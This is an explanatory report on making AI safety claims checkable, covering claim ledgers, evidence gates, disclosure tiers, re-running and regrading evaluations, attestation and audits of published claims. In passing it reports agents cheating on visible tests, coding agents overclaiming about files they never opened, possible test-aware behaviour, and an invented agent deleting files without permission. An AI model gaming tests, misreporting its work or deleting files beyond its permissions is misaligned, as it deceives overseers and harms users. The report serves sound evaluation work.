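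Some researchers who worry that registration suits exploratory work badly, because they do not yet know what to predict, can explore first and register the follow-up. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) tested safety instructions on groups of AI agents in 16 languages. Its first study was unregistered, and the next three were registered on OSF, one of them between its exploratory and confirmatory stages.

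In an early experiment by Vaid, a third of the agents in teams cheated in the first round, before there was any cheating to copy. Vaid wrote a new protocol and traced the cheating to one sentence in the instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the agents working alone with that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams without it.

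## How a public claim ledger works

Vaid planned every experiment in advance, yet the abstract still makes a broader claim about cheating than the results support. A pre-registered plan governs only how researchers run a test, and a claim ledger covers how they, or a company's marketing staff, describe the result afterwards.

Most of the ledgers described below come from robotics, AI-assisted research and publishing rather than AI safety. The two closest to AI safety are a ledger from research on how language models refuse requests and a proposal for conference papers. None is a developer's ledger of safety claims about its own product.

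### The parts of an entry

A full entry has nine fields, although existing ledgers usually have only some of them.

| Field | What the owner records | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A permanent number | Readers can't tell which claim a correction refers to |
| Wording | The exact sentence | The claim grows as people repeat it |
| Type | Measurement, inference or judgment, for example | The owner backs a judgment with evidence for a measurement |
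| Scope | Model version, safeguards, tasks and test conditions | Readers apply the claim to the next version |
| Evidence | The evidence packet and its hash | The owner can swap the files |
| Not shown | Nearby claims that the evidence does not support | Readers assume those claims are true as well |
| Falsifier | A result that would overturn the claim | The owner can explain away any bad result |
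| Status | Supported, narrowed or withdrawn, for example | An old claim looks current |
| Dates | When the owner wrote the entry and changed its status | Readers can't tell what the owner knew at the time |

Some ledgers grade claims as well as sorting them. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026), a legal paper on the oversight of AI agents, sorts its own claims into seven types, including empirical, legal and normative ones. It grades the evidence for each claim from A (established) to E (unverified or perishable), and separately grades how much the paper's thesis depends on the claim. A claim is "critical" if the thesis would fail or need narrowing without it, and "peripheral" if it is only an illustration. A reader with little time could start with the critical claims that have weak evidence.

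The "not shown" field is easy to fill with harmless disclaimers, such as that no test covers every possible use. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for evaluating AI systems, improves on this by pairing each headline claim with its nearest unsupported case. If the claim is that an agent rarely deletes files when tidying up a project, the nearest unsupported case might be the same agent moving a project to a new server. Under the protocol, evaluators also report how often they reached no verdict. If a grader is right 99% of the time when it gives a verdict but gives none in a third of cases, it returns a correct verdict in only 66% of all cases.

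An entry can also record a positive control, like the one for the file-deletion test. In the ledger behind *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, the research on refusals, every number has a control or a detection limit. One test used a score to judge whether a pattern of activity inside a model belonged to a group of patterns linked to moral content. At one position in the model, known members of the group scored 0.40 to 0.47, while the top 5% of random patterns scored above 0.557. So a low score there couldn't show that a pattern was outside the group, but without the control it would have looked like a finding.

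### Why wrong entries stay in the ledger

In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Joyjeet Singh (2026) tested a neural network that predicts how a four-legged robot called ANYmal D will move. Singh never edits an entry in the project's ledger in place. When a claim turns out to be wrong, Singh keeps the old text, marks it superseded, and adds a pointer to its replacement. Of the ledger's 310 entries, 24 are superseded.

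The number of superseded entries overstates how often the evidence went against a claim. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026), an earlier paper on the same project, breaks down the 24 entries by reason. Singh withdrew nine claims, about 3% of the ledger, because of evidence and eight because of how they framed a result. Singh closed the other seven, all early hypotheses, as housekeeping.

One withdrawn claim was that the simulator does worse than predicting that nothing will change, which was true under only one of four ways of averaging the error. Singh had also described a decision rule as pre-registered, although it was added to the project's version history 2.9 hours after the runs finished. In another case, Singh had treated 3,200 overlapping stretches of movement as independent, when they came from only four independent ones.

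There are practical reasons to keep entries that turned out to be wrong. Someone may already have cited the claim, and if the owner rewrites the entry, the citation will point to a sentence that whoever cited it never saw. If the owner deletes the entry, someone can present the same claim a year later as a new finding. Old mistakes also help readers decide what to check. A reader who knows that a project once counted overlapping data as independent will look for the same mistake in its other results.

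Keeping mistakes visible makes an honest owner look worse than one who never checks for them. A ledger with no superseded entries could belong to a very careful developer or a careless one. In Singh's project, all nine evidence-based withdrawals came from the project's own checks, and no independent group has reproduced the results.

The rule against editing also depends on the owner, who controls the file and could rewrite it. An outside archive copied the history of Singh's simulator project on 21 August 2026, so readers can compare the entries that existed then with the current ones. A developer's ledger would need regular outside copies or a timestamped hash of each version.

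### Matching the evidence to the claim

*ResearchLoop*, the system for AI-assisted research, sorts claims into classes and requires different evidence for each. A claim about the system's design needs only a specification. A claim about what happened during a project needs records such as run reports. An empirical claim, for example that the system reduces errors, needs controlled runs, a fixed baseline, saved transcripts and metrics chosen in advance. Quick runs that only check whether the software works can't support any result.

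A person writes the requirements for a claim as a checklist, called a gate, and a program checks whether the project meets them. If it does, the claim is "admitted", and the researchers may state it in their paper within the scope the gate allows. If something is missing, the claim is "blocked", and if the evidence points the other way, it is "contradicted". Blocked claims stay in the ledger as a record of what evidence is missing. For instance, the claim that ResearchLoop reduces unsupported statements stayed blocked through the project's first three versions because the team had no controlled runs. The team admitted it after a controlled study, but only for results scored by an automatic script.

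This stops researchers from presenting a design document as proof that the design works. But the check can be shallow. The example gate for a claim that a design works requires a list of controlled runs, a fixed baseline and a file of scores, and the program checks only that these files exist. A study that found no effect would produce the same kinds of files, so someone still has to read them to see whether they support the claim.

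The project's own ledger also shows how a status can mislead. In version six, 225 runs showed no effect of the gate on claim quality. The team described this as a properly powered negative result but filed it as "blocked", which suggests missing evidence, rather than "contradicted". A later study of 16 tasks found that removing the gate raised the share of unsupported claims by 5.4 percentage points, and the team accepted the claim that the gate helps.

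According to the ledger, a well-powered replication that found no measurable effect would overturn that claim. The version-six experiment came earlier, so it wasn't a replication, but it is similar enough to be relevant. Readers can discover the conflict because the team kept the old entry, but the admitted entry doesn't link to it.

### Pairing each claim with a falsifier

Tiltack, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable*, propose a protocol for publishing claims that AI helped to produce, such as those in news reports and scientific papers. They start with the problem that someone can change a claim's meaning by rewording it after an editor has approved it. The evidence and approval are genuine, but they apply to the old wording. Under the protocol, an approval covers one exact version, and a change in meaning requires a new approval. A developer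 could create the same problem by updating a model and copying the safety paragraph from the old system card into the new one.

The paper includes a ledger of nine claims about the protocol itself. Each row gives the claim, its current support, and a "direct falsifier or open gate". One claim is that the protocol's rules hold in a limited set of simulated cases. Its support is a set of ten models with 110,764 safe states, plus 76 deliberately unsafe setups that behaved as expected. The claim would fail if a rule violation were found among the states classed as safe, or if a planted fault passed. The soundness of the checking software remains an open gate.

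A ledger would be better with separate fields for falsifiers and open gates. A falsifier is a result that would disprove the claim as written. An open gate is a test that nobody has done yet. "Other settings need further research" is an open gate, and it is compatible with any result. An owner who lists only open gates has not said what result would count against the claim.

A falsifier is also of little use if outsiders can't apply it. The falsifiers in ResearchLoop's ledger refer to a "powered replication", but the entries give no sample size, so the owner could dismiss an unwelcome replication as too small. Outsiders also can't check a falsifier like "seven or more deletions in a fresh run" if only the developer can run the tasks.

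Tiltack and colleagues say that their record cannot show that a claim is true or that the science behind it is good. Nobody has yet tested the protocol in a newsroom or a similar setting.

### The claim inventory proposed for NeurIPS

The proposal closest to AI safety comes from Vishwarupe and colleagues, who want NeurIPS to require a claim inventory from any paper that makes a safety claim about a highly capable general-purpose model. For each claim, the authors would describe the scope, the materials needed to evaluate it and the main uncertainties. They would also choose one of three disclosure tiers:

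| Tier | Who can review the evidence | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | An ordinary empirical claim |
| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors, with a public summary | A strong but qualified claim |
| Restricted | Nobody outside | Background information only |

The scope statement must identify the system tested, the test environment, the other components present (such as monitoring), and the uncertainties. A claim without a scope statement counts as limited in scope, whatever its tier.

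They illustrate the inventory with an invented paper about a model called Frontier-7B. Its title claims that training the model to refuse dangerous requests reduces its "uplift", the help it gives with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, to below a critical threshold. The inventory has three claims:

- **C1, controlled:** the model does not exceed the threshold for medium uplift on a private set of 2,400 prompts.
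- **C2, public:** on a public set of harmful requests, the training changes the refusal rate from 71% to 94%.
- **C3, restricted:** 90 days of monitoring after deployment suggest no escalation in incidents.

For C1, a panel examines the private prompts and scores. It finds the claim adequately supported within its scope, but adds three caveats. The testers did not give the model the software it would need to act as an agent. They also did not check whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test. Finally, the AI judge disagreed with the majority of human graders on about 8% of a 200-prompt sample, and the threshold calculation did not account for this. If that rate held for the whole set, they would disagree on about 190 prompts. That could reverse the verdict if the model came close enough to the threshold, but the public summary does not give the margin.

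Anyone can rerun the test behind C2. C3 may appear in the paper only as context, because outsiders can't review the monitoring data. Under the proposed rule, restricted evidence can't support a claim that a model is below a threshold, has adequate safeguards or is ready for release.

The rule makes sense because outsiders can't tell a good secret test from a bad one, so a claim based on a secret test would rest entirely on the developer's word. However, some tests of dangerous capabilities may be too sensitive even for a confidential panel, and a developer could not use a good result from one of them. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that readers can learn something about a claim from a developer's inability to offer even controlled review. The rule is less suitable for warnings. As written, it covers any claim about crossing a threshold, including a claim that a model has become dangerous,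 but a developer with secret evidence of danger should be free to give a strong warning.

The example also contains errors, which the inventory makes easy to spot. According to C2, training "reduces" the refusal rate, but the rate rises by 23 percentage points. The scope statement for C1 lists the judge's error rate as not estimated, but the panel cites an estimate. More seriously, none of the three claims supports the title's statement that refusal training reduces uplift. The testers ran C1 on a version with relaxed refusals and did not compare it to an untrained model, and C2 measures refusals, not uplift.

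Authors might choose the controlled tier to hide embarrassing prompts, so reviewers and the panel could challenge the choice. If authors refused to change an unjustified tier, their claim would be described in weaker terms. Choosing a tier in bad faith would lead to rejection. The panel would have five to seven members and confidentially review at most five papers per conference cycle in its pilot, which would take 200 to 300 hours of their time. The first year would need only the inventory and a short checklist, not a panel.

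A claim inventory also falls short of a full ledger because it covers only one paper and has no status field. Readers of an old paper would not learn that its authors had since withdrawn a claim. NeurIPS has no authority over system cards, so developers could keep making the same claims there without an inventory.

### Three entries for the file-deletion agent

The developer of the invented coding agent could keep a ledger like this, assuming that version 1 passed the registered test with no unauthorised deletions in 299 tasks:

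| Field | FD-1 | FD-2 | FD-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | The agent is safe to use on software projects | Version 1 deletes files without permission in under 1% of tidying tasks | Version 2 deletes files without permission in under 1% of tidying tasks |
| Type | Judgment | Inference from a sample | Inference from a sample |
| Scope | None given | Version 1 with its permission filter, one attempt per task | Version 2 with the same filter, one attempt per task |
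| Evidence | Packet A and its hash: no deletions in 299 tasks | Packet A and its hash | Packet B and its hash: one deletion in 299 tasks, first counted as none |
| Not shown | That other harms are rare, or that a 1% rate is acceptable | That the rate is as low when the agent moves a project to a new server | That the true rate is above 1% |
| Falsifier | None given | Seven or more deletions in a fresh run of 299 tasks | Seven or more deletions in a fresh run of 299 tasks |
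| Status | Narrowed to FD-2 | Supported | Withdrawn, result undecided |
| Dates | Published 2 March, narrowed 9 March | Published 9 March, evidence rechecked 22 May | Published 4 May, withdrawn 20 May |

FD-1 and FD-2 use the same evidence. Because the ledger keeps both, readers can see that the developer first claimed the agent was safe and a week later claimed only a low rate of one kind of failure in one kind of task. On an ordinary website, the developer could have replaced the first claim with the second without leaving a record.

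The developer withdrew FD-3 after finding that its grading script had missed a deletion. Under the registered rule, one deletion makes the result undecided. The claim may still be true, so the status gives the reason for the withdrawal. Users of version 2 can see that no current claim about deletions covers their version.

The missed deletion also affects FD-2, because the same script graded version 1. A single missed deletion in packet A would make the FD-2 result undecided too. The developer rechecked packet A and recorded the date of the recheck there. Entries that share a grader, dataset or code should link to each other, so that an owner who finds an error in one knows to check the rest.

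### The owner picks the entries and grades them

A ledger can be accurate and still mislead by omission. If the agent often leaks passwords, the developer can publish 300 true entries about other things and leave that out. Outsiders can look for gaps by comparing the ledger with the system card, since every safety claim in the card should have an entry. They can also check that every publicly registered test led to an entry, whatever the result. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a similar check for papers that declare no safety claims but make them anyway. These checks would not reveal a test that the developer never registered or mentioned.

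The owner usually also decides whether the evidence is good enough. *FactReview* (2026), a peer-review tool, gives that decision to software rather than a paper's authors. A language model judges the evidence for each claim, and a program then applies fixed rules to label the claim supported, unverified, questioned or flawed.

However, automatic graders make many mistakes. In *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability*, an AI agent checked 2,335 claims about news, climate and science against the evidence for them. It chose the right label for 67.6% of them, compared with 38.3% for the best simple text classifier. It flagged 1,270 of the 1,435 claims that had a problem, but also 295 of the 900 that the evidence supported. Of the 770 claims it passed, 165 (21%) had a problem. That share would be lower in a ledger with a smaller proportion of bad claims than the 61% in this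 test. Such a grader could help outsiders decide what to check first, but its approval is not enough to mark a safety claim "supported".

Agreement between several checking programs isn't conclusive either. In one of Tiltack and colleagues' test cases, four pairings of programs all returned a pass even though the requirement was ambiguous.

A long ledger can look more rigorous than it is. One entry in Singh's ledger records that all 19 phrases attributed to other papers matched the originals, but Singh notes that three of them are single common words, so those matches verify nothing. *ResearchLoop* reports that its final package passed 159 of 159 checks, some of them on file formats and on whether the PDF concealed the authors' names. Passing those checks doesn't make the study's main result any less likely to be due to chance. *ResearchLoop* also warns that evidence gates can turn into paperwork,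 and acknowledges that a simple checklist may be enough for some projects.

### Do ledgers make claims more accurate?

No published study appears to have tested whether a public claim ledger makes the claims in it more accurate. The nearest evidence is ResearchLoop's controlled study, in which a language model wrote reports on 16 software research tasks, three times each. With the full system, about 5% of the reports' claims were unsupported, compared with about 13% under an ordinary prompt. The difference of 8.43 percentage points was not statistically significant in a comparison across the 16 tasks (P = 0.081).

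The larger problem is that the scoring script counted a claim as "supported" if it referred to a file, table, metric or calculation that existed in the project, so a false claim that named a real file would pass. The study therefore suggests that the system makes a model cite its evidence more often, as instructed, but not that the claims are more often true.

A second experiment did measure correctness, but of code rather than claims. A coding agent worked through 50 steps from 15 scientific programming problems. It passed the official tests on 24 steps with ResearchLoop's instructions and on 7 without them. The P value was 0.0004, but this treats the steps as independent, and many belong to the same problem. Each version ran only once. The agent also used the whole protocol, so the ledger's share of the improvement is unknown.

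Neither experiment involved outside readers, whose scrutiny is the main reason to make a ledger public. A direct test would randomly assign developers to write their system cards with or without a public ledger, then have independent reviewers count the claims that go beyond the evidence.

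## What public code lets a reader re-run

Reviewers need to see the evidence for a safety claim to judge whether the claim goes beyond it. A developer may publish its code but withhold the prompts, the model's answers or the model itself, and each omission rules out some checks.

### Five levels of checking

| Level | What the reader does | What the reader needs | Errors it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
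| 1. Hash check | Compares the released files with their recorded hashes | The files and hashes | Someone replaced or damaged a file |
| 2. Recomputation | Recalculates the published tables from stored scores | The scores and analysis code | Arithmetic slips, unreported exclusions, the wrong statistical test |
| 3. Regrading | Grades the stored answers again | The answers, grading code and instructions | A faulty script or a lenient judge |
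| 4. Re-run | Gives the model the same test again | The prompts, the surrounding software and the same model | Invented answers, a lucky run, results from another model version |
| 5. Rebuild | Writes the test again from its description | A full description and the same model | Bugs in the original code, results that depend on unreported details |

If the grading script in the file-deletion test misses a deletion, a hash check and a recomputation will both still succeed, because the stored score already contains the mistake. Regrading with a better script would reveal the mistake if the developer kept a list of the files before and after each task. If the developer tested a different version of the agent from the one it named, a reader would probably have to re-run the test to notice.

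### What recent releases allow

*Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents respect a user's requirements when they pass work to one another. The public release includes the scored runs, the scoring code, and a script that regenerates every result table and compares it with the published values. It includes only hashes of the models' full responses, which are available on request.

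With the full responses, a reader can sometimes find errors that the scores alone don't show. In a first pilot, the software could not read any verdicts from the model that checked the agents' work, because the model had wrapped each valid answer in an extra label. A reader with only the scores would have seen a model that failed every time. Chen and colleagues read the same stored outputs with corrected code and recovered all 58 verdicts.

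Their system includes a gate that rejects a list of requirements if it looks incomplete or altered. They also wrote a second version of this gate in another programming language, without reusing any of the original code, and the two versions agreed on all 240 recorded cases. A programming error is therefore unlikely, but both versions follow the same rules, so a mistake in the rules would appear in both.

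*SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that draft plans for responding to cyberattacks, using 200 real incidents from a financial-sector security team. The public package checks the hashes of its files and regenerates the results without calling the models again. The original incident records are private, so outsiders can't compare them with the anonymised versions.

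Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, audited software that searches records of a computer's activity for signs of intruders. Readers can recompute the performance figures from the released scores, but the training inputs, full run records and pre-registered plans are private. Moon and colleagues disclose this, so readers can tell which results they have to take on trust. The team also notes that it checked its numbers against more evidence than the public can see, and rates itself only partly compliant with one of its own six reporting rules.

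Regrading can also measure how consistent a judge model is. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked coding agents to review sets of files containing planted defects. In 774 runs, the agent left some files unopened, and a judge model decided whether its report was misleading about this. Smyth and colleagues then collected eight verdicts on each of those runs. All eight agreed in 91.1% of runs, and the share of reports judged misleading hardly changed, from 80.4% in the original grading to an average of 81.1%. The same model gave every verdict, so these figures measure its consistency, not its accuracy.

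### Regrading a coding archive

Answers to coding tasks are easier to regrade because a program can check whether they work. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports two pre-registered studies that regraded such answers. Both used patches (changes to software) that AI agents had written and other researchers had published with pass or fail verdicts. Ding and colleagues ran the tests on the stored patches but did not ask the agents for new ones, so this was a demanding form of regrading and not a full re-run.

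One study used the archive of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code and uses test results to choose among the new versions. The researchers first graded the stored test logs again, and 5,999 of the 6,006 verdicts matched. They then executed the tests for 1,929 of the evaluations six times each, three times with ample computing power and three times with very little. The shortage of computing power made almost no difference. But 23 archived verdicts (1.2%) differed from all six new ones:

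- Nine involved tests that load a web page, which the isolated computer could not reach.
- Seven followed a change to the list of tests that a patch must pass.
- Seven had no known cause, and did not recur on a second computer.

Rebuilt copies of the software environment changed another small set of verdicts, 16 in all.

None of this changed which version of the agent came out best or how the system's three variants ranked. But the best version had solved 100 tasks and the runner-up 87, and the researchers knew those margins when they wrote the plan. A safety test can have a much smaller margin. In the file-deletion test, one changed verdict is enough to turn a pass into an undecided result, and a 1.2% rate of change would affect three or four of the 299 verdicts.

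The other study examined a setting that cuts off internet access during grading. None of the 281 previously accepted patches in the analysis failed under it, but the setting changed nothing for 222 of them, so only 59 tested it. By the formula for the file-deletion test, 59 clean results give an upper bound of 4.95% on the rate of wrong rejections. The researchers wanted to rule out a rate of 3%, which would have taken 99 clean results. They conclude that the study gives no assurance that the setting is safe to use.

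A test on 11 hand-picked tasks revealed a grading fault. The offline grader had only the software packages that the reference solution needs, so it accepted the reference solution on every task but rejected 6 of 15 other patches that had passed before. All six passed once the grader had the packages they needed. A developer that checks its grader only against a reference solution would miss this fault.

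### When a re-run gives a different answer

Most commercial models run only on the provider's servers, and the provider may update or retire them. Even an unchanged model may answer the same request differently. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. That changes the rounding, and a tiny difference can change which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely.

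Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, measured this variation in a pre-registered study. They wanted a language model to judge partly finished solutions to arithmetic problems, and first checked whether the judge was consistent. They sent it 100 requests, each for a ranking of ten candidates, and resent the identical requests at least 24 hours later. Their plan required 99% of the rankings to match, but only 78 of the 100 did, so the judge failed. The provider returned the same model name and other technical details both times.

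Another measure would have made the same data look much better. The judge's top choice was the same in 95 of the 100 cases, and it put 98.6% of candidate pairs in the same order. Zhu and Zhang had fixed the measure in advance and ruled out switching to a more favorable one.

The delay did not cause the mismatches, since in a follow-up 80.5% of rankings matched within a day and 80.0% matched across days. Typical agreement at four providers ranged from 74% to 88%. The identifier DeepSeek returned for its exact deployment never changed, yet only 87.9% of its rankings matched. The researchers also ran an open model on their own server, with software designed to remove the effect of batching. Excluding malformed replies, agreement was 98.7% when the server was quiet and 89.3% when it was busy.

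These results are close to a worst case, because many of the candidates were almost tied and a full ranking changes whenever two neighbours swap places. Overall rates can be much steadier. Across three reruns of SOCpilot's 200 incidents, the share with a policy violation stayed between 87.0% and 87.5%, even though Barbieri and colleagues could not fix the providers' random seeds.

The host may also affect the results. Smyth and colleagues ran the open model DeepSeek-V4-Flash through two hosting companies, and its reports missed 61% of the planted defects at one and 42% at the other. An outsider using nominally the same model could therefore fail to reproduce an honest result.

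Outsiders should usually compare rates instead of individual answers, and the registered plan should state how large a difference would count against the claim. Even a good agent will sometimes delete a file in a fresh run of the 299 file-deletion tasks, so one deletion in a re-run is poor evidence that the developer cheated. Zhu and Zhang recommend measuring the variation in a pilot before setting any threshold. They estimate that a pilot with about 2% of their study's calls would have shown that their 99% requirement could not be met.

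### Reasons to withhold material

Developers have good reasons to keep some material private. Some of it could be misused, and published test questions can inflate later models' scores if they end up in training data. Developers also treat model weights as trade secrets because a competitor could copy the model.

Smyth and colleagues withhold the files, defect list and code of their benchmark, OverclaimBench, because a model trained on them might recognise the planted defects. They plan to share all of this material with vetted safety organisations and qualified researchers after publication, an arrangement much like the controlled tier in the NeurIPS proposal. Recipients must agree not to redistribute the material or train models on it.

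Vetted access allows a thorough check, but only by people the authors approve. If the authors also published the scores for each run and the analysis code, anyone could do part of this check by recomputing the results without seeing the test files. Ding and colleagues similarly release verdicts and hashes but not the patches, partly to keep solutions out of training data. OverclaimBench is also only partly secret, because the paper's appendix lists the planted defects and names most of the files that contain them.

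### Proving which test ran on which model

A developer could keep its model secret and still give evidence of which test it ran. One method uses a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a computer that encrypts its memory. As RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains, it is meant to protect data and code even if an attacker controls the operating system. An attested test could work like this:

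1. The developer loads the encrypted model, and the tester loads the encrypted test.
2. The protected environment computes a hash of each.
3. It runs the test.
4. The hardware signs a statement, called an attestation, that links the hashes to the results.
5. A reader checks the signature with the hardware maker's public key, then compares the hashes with those the developer and tester published.

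*Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype on Amazon's cloud. Benchmarks gave the expected results, but running the model cost 2.2 times as much as on an ordinary processor and 21.7 times as much as on a graphics processor, the usual hardware for large models. Readers also have to trust the company that makes the secure hardware.

A system with a valid attestation can still have a security flaw. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a flaw in a protected environment that WhatsApp built for AI features. An attacker could have added fake devices to the machine's configuration and used them to read users' messages. The attestation would still have looked valid because it did not cover that part of the configuration. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, has since extended the attestation to cover it.

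Attestation alone does not prevent selective reporting either. A developer could repeat an attested test and publish only a pass, and catching this would require an outside record of every run.

Testers may also want to keep their questions secret. In a double-blind evaluation, the developer does not see the questions and the testers do not get the model's weights. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced what it called the first such evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the auditing institute AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unreleased prompts from MLCommons, an industry group. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested it with its own prompts. The pilot used one of Google's smaller models.

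A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a hardware maker. The developer first publishes a commitment to the model, which works like a salted hash. The developer then proves that the committed model produced a particular output from a particular input, without revealing the weights. Producing the proof takes more computation than running the model.

Audrey Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check — Together!*, combines several of these tools in a proposal for public replay. Tang, a former digital minister of Taiwan, points out that the "Model 4.5" people use today may differ from the "Model 4.5" they use tomorrow. The proposal has three steps:

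1. The developer includes a hash of each deployed version in the model's name, and runs the model in a way that lets others reproduce its answers exactly.
2. It runs the system card's tests in a trusted execution environment, which records complete transcripts, hashes of the inputs and an attestation.
3. It places an identical copy of the model in escrow, with a release schedule fixed in advance. Outsiders can later check the hash and replay the tests.

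Before the release, zero-knowledge proofs could provide some of the same evidence.

Replay would make it risky to lie in a system card, because anyone could eventually expose the lie. Tang suggests releasing a model once public models surpass it on every tracked risk, but that might be too late to help the model's users, and someone would have to decide when it had happened. Exact replay is difficult, and Zhu and Zhang did not achieve it even on a quiet server. The hash would also have to cover the system prompt and filters, or the developer could weaken the safeguards without changing the model's name.

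### Reproducing a badly chosen test

If a test is badly chosen, re-running correct code will reproduce its flaws. Moon and colleagues reproduced the reported precision of 0.938 for ThreaTrace, an intrusion detector. Precision normally means the share of alarms that are correct, but only 7 of ThreaTrace's 994 alarms were for items that its benchmark labels as part of an attack. The scoring code ignores false alarms within two steps of any attack item. It also gives credit for missed attack items within two steps of a detected one, so it counts 12,847 successes from 994 alarms.

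A reader who used the same scoring code to recompute, regrade or re-run the test would get 0.938 again, and an attestation would confirm that the code had run. Moon and colleagues found the problem by reading the public code and counting the alarms in the ordinary way. By reading the code, they also found that four of the nine detectors they inspected used the test's own answers to choose a model version or an alarm threshold.

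The gate built by Chen and colleagues has a similar limitation. It blocked all 76 unsafe decisions that followed an attacker's planted instruction, and the second version of the code gave the same result in every case. But the researchers took some of the gate's word lists from the templates they used to write the attacks, and they warn that they did not test attacks with other wording.

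## How many published safety claims can be checked

Outsiders can regrade or re-run a test only if its author has published enough about it, and several audits suggest that most authors publish too little. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* tried to verify developers' claims about the performance, safety and reliability of their models, using only the information released with each claim. Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* graded the support for claims in test reports and in model cards, the documents that accompany a published model. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) examined papers that introduce well-known capability tests. Two more counts come from *Evaluation Cards*, which collects published test results, and from Öztürk, the developer of PRML, who read case studies from a testing programme in Singapore.

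| Audit | Sample | Scoring | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaudhury | 61 claims in 16 public documents from 12 model creators | Six-field rubric for whether an outsider could reproduce the claim | 21% directly verifiable |
| Mahule | 412 claims in 68 model cards and 24 test reports | Three-point scale of support | 38.1% well supported |
| *Evaluation Cards* | 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric | Software checks for the settings needed to repeat the test | 96.5% lack at least one |
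| Moghadasi and Ghaderi | 12 benchmark papers | 0, 0.5 or 1 in up to five areas | Mean of 0.38 for agent tests, 0.66 for older tests |
| Öztürk, on Manifund | 29 case studies | Whether a reader can work out the pass rule | 3 of 29 |

### Verifiable claims and supported claims

Chaudhury's 21% is 13 of the 61 claims. The main problems were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test, and no access to the material behind it. If the claims were a random sample, the true share could be from about 13% to 33%, but the uncertainty is larger because the claims came from only 16 documents. Chaudhury calls the audit a proof of concept and designed the rubric for it, and a stricter or looser rubric might give a different figure. A claim that fails the rubric may still be true. For example, a developer may have counted a model's refusals correctly without publishing the prompts.

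Safety claims did worst in Mahule's audit. Only 26.3% were well supported and 28.1% had no real support, compared with 38.1% and 20.1% across all types of claim. Mahule gives a range of 33.5% to 42.8% for the overall share of well-supported claims, which is about what 412 independent claims would produce. But a card with one poorly supported claim probably has others, so the range should be wider.

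The sample also provides little evidence about the largest developers, because the model cards came from Hugging Face, where anyone can publish a model, and the test reports came from HELM, a Stanford project that tests other organisations' models. The two audits used different samples and addressed different questions, but both found that a minority of claims held up, so that general finding is more reliable than either percentage.

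### Missing settings

*Evaluation Cards* requires few details to count a test as repeatable. For an ordinary benchmark, it checks only for the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, and the maximum length of an answer. For tests of agents, it also checks for the evaluation plan and its limits. No agent result included either of these.

Some of the missing settings may be in the original reports. The database draws on leaderboards, testing software and volunteer contributions, so it can miss details that developers published elsewhere. Its documentation figure has the same problem. The median benchmark had 3 of 28 documentation fields filled in (10.7%), but most of this documentation comes from automatically generated cards, which only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had. The median benchmark therefore had no card, so its figure can be low even if its developers documented it well.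 Among benchmarks with results for GPT-5, an OpenAI model, documentation was 93% complete for those with a card and 11% complete for the rest.

The database gives better evidence of why the settings matter. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than five points. Three organisations reported scores for GPT-5 ranging from 84.7% to 98.9% on MATH-500, a set of maths problems. Without the settings, a reader can't tell whether the organisations ran different tests or one of them made a mistake. Such comparisons are rarely possible, because 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party.

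In the database, 0.8% of safety benchmark results came from the developer alone, compared with 15.1% of agent benchmark results. The safety figure may be too low, because the database would miss a private safety test that appears only in a system card, unless someone had added it.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi began their audit after finding two reports whose scores for nominally the same model on a coding test differed by about ten points. They spent an afternoon reading and could not find out why. They then scored 12 papers on how well each documented the benchmark, the software around the model, the model's settings, the cost and the types of failure. None of the eight papers on agent tests gave a hash of the packaged software environment. Several gave only a tag, a label that its owner can later move to a different package. Someone following the same instructions a year later could therefore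 unknowingly run a different test.

They suggest that the agent papers scored lower partly because only those papers were scored on the surrounding software. Their own table contradicts this, since the agent papers averaged 0.44 in that area, above their overall mean of 0.38. Leaving that area out lowers the agent papers' mean to 0.36, compared with 0.66 for the older tests.

The audit is a pilot in which one person scored each paper once. For two papers, the scores are based on an abstract and a code repository because the full text would not load. The audit found omissions but no false statements, so Moghadasi and Ghaderi expect software that records settings automatically to help more than stricter reviewers would.

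### Missing pass marks

Readers need the pass rule as well as the settings. AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) describes a Singapore programme that pairs companies using generative AI with specialist testers. It covers applications built on AI models, not the models themselves. Participants publish a case study in a set format, with the thresholds that separate good results from bad ones, but the results stay confidential.

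Öztürk read all 29 case studies from the 2025 and 2026 rounds. A reader could work out the pass rule in three of them, and only one gave a number: 80%, a US federal agency's benchmark for bias audits. Öztürk first wrote that a New York City law had required this number, then publicly corrected the claim because the law requires the audit and its disclosure but not the 80% mark.

Öztürk has a commercial interest in the finding. Öztürk's company sells a signed record of acceptance criteria that both sides agree on before testing, according to PyPI. The count also depends on one person's reading, although Öztürk published the classification of each case study so that others can dispute it. Testers may have set a threshold even if their case study doesn't state one. Even a complete case study would not let a reader check a pass, because it would give the pass mark but not the score.

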